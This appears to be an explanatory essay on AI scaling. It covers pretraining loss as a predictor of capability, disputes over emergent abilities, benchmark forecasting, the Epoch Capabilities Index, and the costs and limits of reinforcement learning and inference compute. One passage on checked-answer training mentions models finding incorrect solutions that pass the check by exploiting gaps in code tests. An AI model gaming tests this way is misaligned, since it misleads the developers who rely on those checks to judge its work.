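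The table shows the loss at which some abilities arrived, but it doesn't show that the loss caused them, because OpenAI was also changing its later training, its software and how much its models reasoned before answering over the same years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from other sources, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger network. The loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, and the results on open mathematical problems date from that period. This is what one would expect if Pachocki is right, though reinforcement learning was also advancing at the time.

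The loss given for written reasoning is also imprecise, because it depends on what Pachocki means by "productive". Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022, before GPT-4 came out, that asking for intermediate steps improved the answers of models with around 100 billion parameters. Pachocki may mean something stronger, for example that the reasoning had become good enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

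Aubard stresses that the last row is an extrapolation. The earlier rows were not forecasts, because people matched the abilities to the losses afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### What the measure leaves out

OpenAI's sample is useful because it stays the same from model to model, and because private code is less likely than a public test to leak into the training data. Pachocki argues that ordinary tests quickly stop being useful as models improve, while loss has remained informative. Raschka is struck by how well loss still matches people's impressions of how good the models are, even though it measures prediction and not success at tasks.

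It also has serious limits. OpenAI admits that the sample is small. The sample also contains only code, and newer models train on more code than older ones did. Adding code to the training data could lower this loss without improving the model's predictions of legal or medical text. Toby Ord, who described the scaling paradox, has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

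A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also makes losses harder to compare. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that the published curve may not correct for the change. For example, if the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's loss averages 0.91 per token, its total loss is 910. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96, per token, so it wrongly appears worse. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

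Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code either, as Pachocki concedes. If it were 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the reducible loss. If it were 0.30, the same fall would have removed only a quarter. The curve can't show how much room for improvement remains. It also plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute. The old argument needs that graph, because without it nobody can tell how much of the fall in OpenAI's loss came from hardware.

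### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The curve goes back to the first Claude model in 2023, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). It ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

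Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. He supports it with OpenAI's published losses and scores from an index that Anthropic calls AECI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes this as the company's internal measure of overall ability, so its scores are not the ones Epoch AI publishes under the name ECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the figures:

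| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning.

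These models also allow a rare comparison of breadth of ability. GPT-4o scored 5% on Chollet's first set of grid puzzles, and an early version of o3 scored 76%. A kind of task that had been almost entirely out of reach became feasible although the loss did not change, so abilities can evidently widen without better prediction.

The table also gives Pachocki some support. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without reasoning at length first, so they are more alike than GPT-4o and o1 are. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower, and its score is 10 points higher. With the later stages roughly equal, better prediction went together with more ability, though this is one pair of models and they differed in other ways too.

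Kaplan adds that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by changing how it trains. This matters for proposals to cap loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, one Z in the test sample would give the model an infinite loss, however able it was otherwise.

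### How fast open models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to quantify the progress that loss does not capture. He took every reasoning model for which he could get both an ECI score and the base model, except one that was too large for his machine. This left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on nine collections of text (three of web pages, three of code and three of miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. He adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers.

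He then fitted a formula that predicts the ECI score of the finished model from two things, the loss of its base model and its release date:

ECI score = constant − (a fixed number × loss) + (6.9 × years since a starting date)

If two base models predict text equally well but their finished versions come out a year apart, the formula gives the later one 6.9 more points (uncertainty interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so the 6.9 points equal 52% of their yearly gain (interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress of open models would therefore have happened with no improvement in prediction, and the other half accompanied falling loss.

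Loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in scores, a close fit for a formula this simple. A model's losses on web pages, code and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and the headline figure hardly changed when Ivanov used one kind of text instead of another. This weakens the complaint that OpenAI measured only code, since a lower loss on code is a fair sign of better prediction in general, at least for open models.

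The estimate is weaker evidence about causes. The release date is a proxy for everything that changed apart from loss, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and, possibly, training on the output of stronger closed models. Teaching models to reason at length was new in early 2025, so gains from it may have been unusually quick during these 18 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Like ECI, the 52% figure does not separate breadth from depth.

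### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers were debating how loss relates to abilities well before these figures came out. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Versions of GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition or two-digit multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. On the MMLU exam, models trained with less than about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

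Greater scale has overcome one failure that seemed to show that neural networks lack something essential. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, because it reads text only from left to right. Google's PaLM, a network of the same general design, later beat chance after training with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly eight times as much as GPT-3.

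If abilities really appear without warning, a smooth loss curve is little help in forecasting them. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the tests. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the reported cases appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first.

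The effect is the same as in the earlier 100-step test, where one mistake spoiled the result. On a 50-step task, a model that gets each step right with probability p succeeds with probability p^50:

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the 50-step task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 92% | 1.5% |
| 94% | 4.5% |
| 96% | 13% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |

Accuracy on single steps rises smoothly, but more than three quarters of the gain in success comes from the last 3 percentage points of accuracy. A small test exaggerates the jump further. With 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of failing them all, and a researcher would record that it lacks the ability.

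Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong symbols in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved gradually with model size. When they used more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a harsh enough measure.

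This settled much of the dispute about graphs, and Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility. But someone who wants the 50-step job done still cares about the right-hand column, even if nothing sudden happened inside the network. A smooth measure also helps with forecasting only if someone chooses and tracks it before the ability appears.

Some jumps remain even with a gentler measure. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Models that had reached the same loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size. On several tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise, even with measures that give partial credit. The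 result supports Pachocki's belief that loss is what to watch, at least for models that have had only pretraining. It also suggests that some thresholds are real, although the researchers found them by looking at the tests after training. The figure of 2.2 applies to their own text and tokenizer, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's losses.

### Predicting test scores from computing power

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contains one of the best examples of a forecast of a model's abilities. Before training had finished, the company used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would pass a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The team averaged the logarithm of the pass rates, which rises more smoothly than the pass rates themselves, and left out the 15 hardest problems. The forecast was close. The report also described a task in which models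 had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision given the odds at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing steadily worse on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended the earlier results would have got the direction wrong.

In 2024, Meta forecast Llama 3's score on a set of school science questions in two steps. It first used small training runs to predict the final model's loss on the correct answers from its training compute. It then converted that loss into a test score, using a curve fitted to existing models. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the largest of the small runs used about 10^22 FLOP and the final model used 3.8 × 10^25. But Meta fitted the curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, which could already answer many of the questions, and no such curve exists for a task that no model can do yet.

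Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a later paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, traces the difficulty to changes in the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 25%. A larger model gives the right answer 30%, which lowers the loss on it. If the wrong answer rises to 35%, the larger model still picks it and scores zero. If the wrong answer stays at 25%, the larger model picks the right answer and scores a point. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases, so a forecast of the score also needs to cover how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

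Average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI extended trends across a tenfold increase in compute. His forecasts missed the average score on a hard part of BIG-Bench by a mean of 6 percentage points, and scores on individual tasks by 18.

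*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reviews results that other researchers had used to argue for predictable scaling. Scores followed a simple trend with loss in only 39% of cases. In others, scores jumped, stayed flat or got worse as loss fell. Small changes, such as using a different text to measure loss, could turn a good trend into a bad one.

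Charlie Snell and colleagues described a partial workaround for this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task the models could not yet do. Scores then began to rise at a smaller model size than they otherwise would have, and training on more examples lowered that size further. By extrapolating this trend back to zero examples, the researchers could estimate how large a model would have to be to do the task without extra training. In some cases this worked up to about four times the compute of the models they had used. Companies increase compute by much more than that between generations, but the method can forecast a specific ability that the smaller models lack.

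Forecasts work well for average performance and for tasks that smaller models sometimes manage, but badly for individual tasks that smaller models never manage. A wider range of abilities would come from that last group, so the evidence so far is stronger for improvement in existing abilities than for new ones.

### Whether one index can show breadth

Much of the recent evidence, including Ivanov's, depends on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, because the old tests became too easy. To compare them, the index uses a method from school examinations, in which statisticians estimate the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

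Each model gets one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark gets one number for its difficulty, D, and another, a, for how sharply scores on it rise with ability. The formula for the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. A computer program adjusts all the numbers at once until the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests together. In this invented example, a is 0.1 for both benchmarks:

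| Model's ability | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 120 | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 140 | 88% | 27% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |

The two best models score almost the same on the easy benchmark but still differ clearly on the hard one. Combining the benchmarks avoids the levelling off of scores that makes single tests misleading.

The usual objection is that the index has no natural unit. If we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predicted scores. The predictions also stay the same if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every a. The data therefore can't determine the zero or the size of a point. Epoch AI sets both by convention, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than 130, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice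 as hot as 10.

This objection does not affect Ivanov's 52%, because changing the size of a point changes both of his growth rates by the same proportion. But the figure also depends on the choice of an S-shaped formula. A differently shaped curve would turn the same test scores into a scale that was stretched in some places and squeezed in others, so steady progress on one scale could look like acceleration on the other. The choice of curve therefore affects claims about how fast models gain points, but it mostly does not affect claims about which model is ahead.

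Even the rankings of the top models are uncertain. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, all from late 2025, at 154, 153 and 152, with intervals about 7 or 8 points wide that overlap almost completely. Larger gaps are more reliable, such as the lead GPT-4 held for about a year by Epoch AI's count.

The index can show breadth only to the extent that a single number can describe a model. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that one underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in test scores among some 80 public models. A model that was good at one test was usually good at the others. This modestly supports the idea that pretraining improves many abilities together, and it explains why an index like ECI works as well as it does.

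The remaining fifth still matters for breadth. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics contest, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. It also reported that people preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of an early version of o1 for some writing tasks. An overall gain of 15.5 points on an index doesn't show this unevenness. A small gain on every existing benchmark could also raise the index by as much as a single new ability. The index can't measure an ability that nobody has written a benchmark for, and the abilities that surprise people tend to be of that kind.

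A better way to measure breadth would be to set a pass mark for each of many different tasks and count how many a model passes. The count would depend on who chose the tasks, but readers could at least see which ones had been added to it. ECI can support a claim that breadth has grown only if the scores on the separate benchmarks are also published.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

The clearest evidence for Pachocki's view would be a list of tasks that he published before OpenAI's loss reached 0.70, giving the loss at which models should begin to succeed at each task and the probability that the forecast is right. Outsiders should choose many of the tasks, and most should be ones that current models always fail, because extending an existing trend is much easier than predicting a first success. The forecasts would also have to be more accurate than forecasts based only on the date.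 Loss has fallen year after year while almost everything else about the models improved, so forecasts that were no more accurate than the date-based ones would not show that lower loss was responsible for the new abilities.

Even a successful list would not separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. OpenAI could do this with models it already has. It could give two base models, one with a loss of about 0.90 and the other about 0.76, the same reinforcement learning and the same amount of time to reason, then publish the results task by task. If the second model succeeded at kinds of work where the first failed even after many attempts, better prediction would have widened what the network can do. If both could do the same kinds of work and the second only made fewer mistakes, the gain would be in depth.

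## What computing power adds after pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet o1 could do much more. The difference came from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning before each answer. If both keep producing gains, networks could gain new abilities even if their predictions stopped improving. But the form of reinforcement learning behind most of the recent gains needs tasks with answers that a program can check, and much human work can't be checked that way.

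### Learning from checked answers

The method needs a large set of problems and a program that marks the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists how the marking works in different fields. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one or checks a proof in Lean. It marks code by running tests, factual answers by checking them against a database, and games by the result.

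*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical reinforcement learning procedure. In each training step, the model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems. An attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning. At that limit, the software inserts a message that time is up, and the model has to give its solution. Each solution scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

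The training program then subtracts the average score for a problem from the score of each attempt at it. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. The scores don't show which steps of an attempt helped, and a lucky guess gets as much credit as a sound argument. But over thousands of problems, training strengthens habits that often lead to right answers, such as checking a result, more than habits that rarely do.

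If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with 0.16% for a model that solves it one time in 10,000. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly starts from what the pretrained model can already do occasionally. Better pretraining could widen abilities indirectly, by producing a few successes to learn from on problems the model would otherwise almost never solve. Developers can also supply easier problems of the same kind first.

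According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, this training can go wrong when the model finds incorrect solutions that pass the check, for example by exploiting gaps in the tests for a piece of code.

In reinforcement learning, a model also gets very little information from each attempt. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. In pretraining, every token carries some information, and at Chinchilla's calculated loss of 2.8 bits per token, 14,000 tokens of text carry about 40,000 bits. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay by Toby Ord, points out that the hardest tasks may take more than a million tokens per attempt, which leaves less than one bit per million tokens. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because many of the bits in ordinary text only record which of several equally good words a writer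 chose, which is less useful to learn than whether a proof works.

### Spending more computing power on each answer

The simplest way for a finished model to use extra computing power is to reason for longer, which lets it solve problems that it could not solve in a single pass. Reinforcement learning makes long reasoning useful, because attempts in which the model catches its own mistakes score better, and the model learns to write more like them. In one example from Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, training let a model make good use of about 30 times as many reasoning tokens as before.

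Computing power can also be used to attempt the same problem many times. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a right answer. *Test-Time Compute Scaling* cites a 2024 result by Brown and colleagues, who increased the number of attempts ten-thousandfold. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

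Making many attempts also requires a way to pick out the right one. A proof checker or a set of tests can do this. Without one, the usual substitute is a vote, which works if the right answer is the most common one, even if most attempts are wrong. But if 30% of attempts reach the right answer and 35% make the same mistake, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. Extra attempts therefore help most in fields where answers can be checked automatically, which are also the fields that suit reinforcement learning.

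A developer can also have several copies of a model work as a team, often called a swarm. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) explains that a coordinator divides the job into steps, and an agent can start a step once the steps it depends on are finished. According to Ord, quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), a team of four agents used about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent wrote half as much as the single agent did, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents helps only as much as having a single agent use three to five times as many tokens. If that rate holds, using a thousand times as many agents would help as much as having a single agent use 27 to 125 times as many tokens.

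A model can learn to coordinate a team of agents. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes how the Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train a team's coordinator while leaving the other agents unchanged. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the team scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single agent. Results on large projects have been rougher. The coding company Cursor had a team of agents build a web browser from scratch, and Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* calls the browser a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

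### A curve with a ceiling

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that large-scale reinforcement learning follows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining (OpenAI, 2025), an early sign that returns from these stages are regular. Compared with o1, o3 used about ten times as much compute in this training and ten times as much reasoning per answer, and performance was still rising. OpenAI was describing its own product, however, and did not include the figures outsiders would need to fit a curve.

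Khatri and colleagues supplied a curve six months later, from experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of work by single chips. They set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and measured how often the model solved them as training on about 52,000 others went on. Their formula is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

where R is the success rate, R₀ is the rate near the start, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The table uses B = 2, close to the value for their best procedure.

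| Compute, as a multiple of M | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 6% |
| One half | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

The curve made good predictions. In the longest run, on a network with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours and correctly forecast the next 50,000. A pretraining scaling law predicts some further gain from every increase in compute, but almost all of the gain on this curve comes within a sixteenfold range of compute, after which the curve flattens. With the researchers' best procedure, the ceiling was a success rate of 61%.

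That ceiling depended on the network and how it was trained. In one set of experiments, calculating the last layer in a more precise number format raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer attempts and more problems per step also raised it, although they slowed early progress. A much larger network, with 17 billion active parameters, had a higher ceiling and passed the small network's best result with a sixth of the compute. Many other popular adjustments only changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some procedures that led in short runs had lower ceilings, so a laboratory that compared only short runs could pick the wrong one.

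The study reused a fixed set of problems, so part of the ceiling may exist because the network had learned all it could from them. A laboratory that keeps adding new problems may not reach that ceiling. Nearly all the experiments were in mathematics, though a run that combined mathematics and code gave similar curves for both. The results only partly support the old argument, because more compute brings predictable gains after pretraining only up to a point. Further gains then require a larger network, better problems or a better procedure.

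### What the gains cost

Ord compares inference and reinforcement learning by how much the compute for each must grow to produce the same improvement. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two graphs of scores on AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Increasing reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold only raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope on a logarithmic axis. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later graph for o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

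Ord compares these figures with pretraining by using earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. A hundredfold increase in training compute is about the step from one GPT generation to the next.

| What grows | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% on the contest | Increase worth one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
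| Pretraining | | 100 times |
| Inference compute | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a similar tradeoff, in which cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute. It adds that larger models gain more from each reasoning token on long, hard tasks, so inference compute can't simply replace a stronger model.

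The early gains were nevertheless cheap, because laboratories had started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of pretraining and o3's added 10%, so a tenfold increase raised the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Judging by a chart from xAI, its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. In October 2025, Ord concluded that one more cheap gain might be possible, and that most gains after that would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time somebody uses the model.

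Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is a lot to conclude from a few points on graphs with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better procedures can also change the slope. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best procedure had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though with far less compute than OpenAI had used. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's estimate of the compute increase worth one GPT generation from a millionfold to a thousandfold.

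Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer answers useful, but expects the extra expense to be temporary. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score that December. Epoch AI estimates that the overall cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but cautions that small, cheap models may do better on tests than in real work.

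Progress since then doesn't settle the dispute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI scores the best model of October 2025 at 150 and the best of June 2026 at 162. But Ord expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027, because laboratories still had room to increase reinforcement learning. Pretraining also improved quickly in 2026, so the rise in scores is weak evidence about the exchange rates in the table.

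### Whether recent progress was bought with inference spending

Ord worries about inference because a company pays for training once but for reasoning with every answer, a cost that "can't be made up in volume". If models improved mainly because people spent more and more on each task, progress would stop being useful once a model cost as much as the person it replaced.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that the cost of running models can rise simply because they are doing larger tasks. Suppose a person charges $100 for an hour's work and a model does the same job for $3. If a newer model does a ten-hour job for $30, its bill is ten times as high but still 3% of the human price. Spending has driven progress only if the model's cost has risen as a share of the human price, for example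 if the hour-long job now costs $50. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 did not depend on such a rise, with the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception.

Redwood Research also analysed this question, using data from METR, an organisation that measures models' time horizons. Models completed tasks near the limit of their ability for about 3% of what people would have cost, and this share showed no upward trend across successive models. When Redwood counted only successes that cost at most 1/32 of the human price, the time horizon still doubled about every three months.

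These figures may be too favourable to the models, because at any given task length a model may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks. The costs are also estimates based on token counts and published prices. But a bias that is the same for every model would not hide a rising trend, so the analysis is fairly good evidence that spending alone did not drive progress on METR's tasks. Those tasks are mostly software work, and spending could matter more or less in other kinds of work.

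### Reasoning for longer than in training

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two possible results of letting a model use more reasoning tokens on a task than it ever could during training. If the limit in training was 100,000 tokens and a user allows a million, the model may stop improving at about 100,000 because it has never learned to use more. It may instead keep improving well past that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

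Tillman defines the limit, N, as the amount of compute per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent. A single very long task doesn't set the limit, because the model would have learned little from it. Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope is the actual improvement beyond N divided by the improvement the earlier trend would have given. For example, if a model scores 50% at N and the trend would have given 70% at ten times N, an actual score of 60% means a slope of one half.

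Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 hardly extrapolated, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies don't publish how much compute they used per task in training.

How far extra inference compute can extend a model's abilities depends on whether the model can use more reasoning than it saw in training. A laboratory can't train a model on thousands of problems that each take months of reasoning, because too few such problems have known answers, and each attempt would be very expensive and return at most one bit of information. If the model can't extrapolate, it won't be able to solve those problems until someone can afford to train on them. If it can, training on problems that take a few hours may be enough to make much longer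 ones possible, and extra inference compute then adds tasks that the model could not do before. In that case, a test with a small budget can miss abilities, including dangerous ones, that appear when someone spends more.

Memory is one obstacle. Ord notes that GPT-5.6 Sol can take in about a million tokens at once. Beyond that, the software has to condense the earlier reasoning into a summary, which loses some of it, so Ord guesses that the gains from further reasoning become somewhat smaller. The ARC-AGI-3 games showed that the handling of old reasoning can matter a great deal, and this handling depends on programming as much as on hardware.

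Another obstacle is the difficulty of judging progress. In mathematics, once a model has proved a lemma, it can keep building on it. An intruder can likewise tell when they have got past one of a computer's defences. But a model drafting a business strategy may be unable to tell whether its fifth version is better than its fourth, so a million more tokens may bring no improvement. Tillman therefore expects extrapolation to spread to new fields as models learn to recognise small differences in quality there.

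### Whether the gains reach work that no program can check

Models began to improve faster when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 among models that don't reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether other measures show the same change. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked which best predicted the later data.

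Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures: the index itself, METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests. Two straight lines described these best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which a model writes programs that must learn to sort unusual data into classes, showed no acceleration.

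Epoch AI suggests that the test's conditions explain the result. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and laboratories haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change.

WeirdML doesn't fit neatly into a division between checkable and uncheckable work, because a program marks its answers too. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, the gains may not extend to everything a program can check, and may depend on how closely a task resembles the ones used in training. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they can't show whether the improvement was general. Ord concludes that test scores now overstate progress on all untested tasks.

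*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a controlled experiment. The researchers took a small pretrained network of 4 billion parameters and trained copies of it on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on mathematics problems, and a program checked their answers. Others were trained on open-ended requests, which have no correct answer, and their replies were scored by a reward model, a second network that has learned from human judgements which replies people prefer. All scores in the table are percentages. The conversation scores show how often another language model judged the reply better than that of a fixed rival.

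| Training after pretraining | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, checked against known answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, scored by the reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
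| Open-ended requests, scored by the reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics carried over almost completely to programming, though the problems contained hardly any code. It also improved conversation, with gains 45% as large as those from open-ended training on one test and 71% as large on the other. More training on checkable questions didn't make up for the lack of open-ended rewards. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, scored about the same in conversation as the copy trained on mathematics.

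Training on open-ended requests carried over to mathematics more than the reverse. The copy trained only on open-ended requests never saw a correct answer, yet it did about as well in mathematics as the one trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already reflect some knowledge of what correct reasoning looks like. This amount of training may also mainly bring out what a small network learned in pretraining, in which case many kinds of training would work. The training did improve more than the format of the answers, since the trained copies made fewer reasoning errors and, on a hard mathematics contest, were more likely than the original to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts.

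These runs took about three hours on eight chips, and laboratories train for far longer, so the largest networks may behave differently. Part of the early gain in conversation may also come from a pretrained network learning to answer requests at all, which any training of this kind would teach it. High scores from a language model acting as judge also don't show that a network can give sound legal advice.

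The evidence for large models is mostly indirect. OpenAI reported that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks, and that o3 was especially strong in programming, consulting and coming up with ideas. Consulting work can't be checked automatically, so o3's strength there looks like carry-over from training on checkable tasks. But OpenAI didn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of its other training, and o3 may also have had more or better human feedback.

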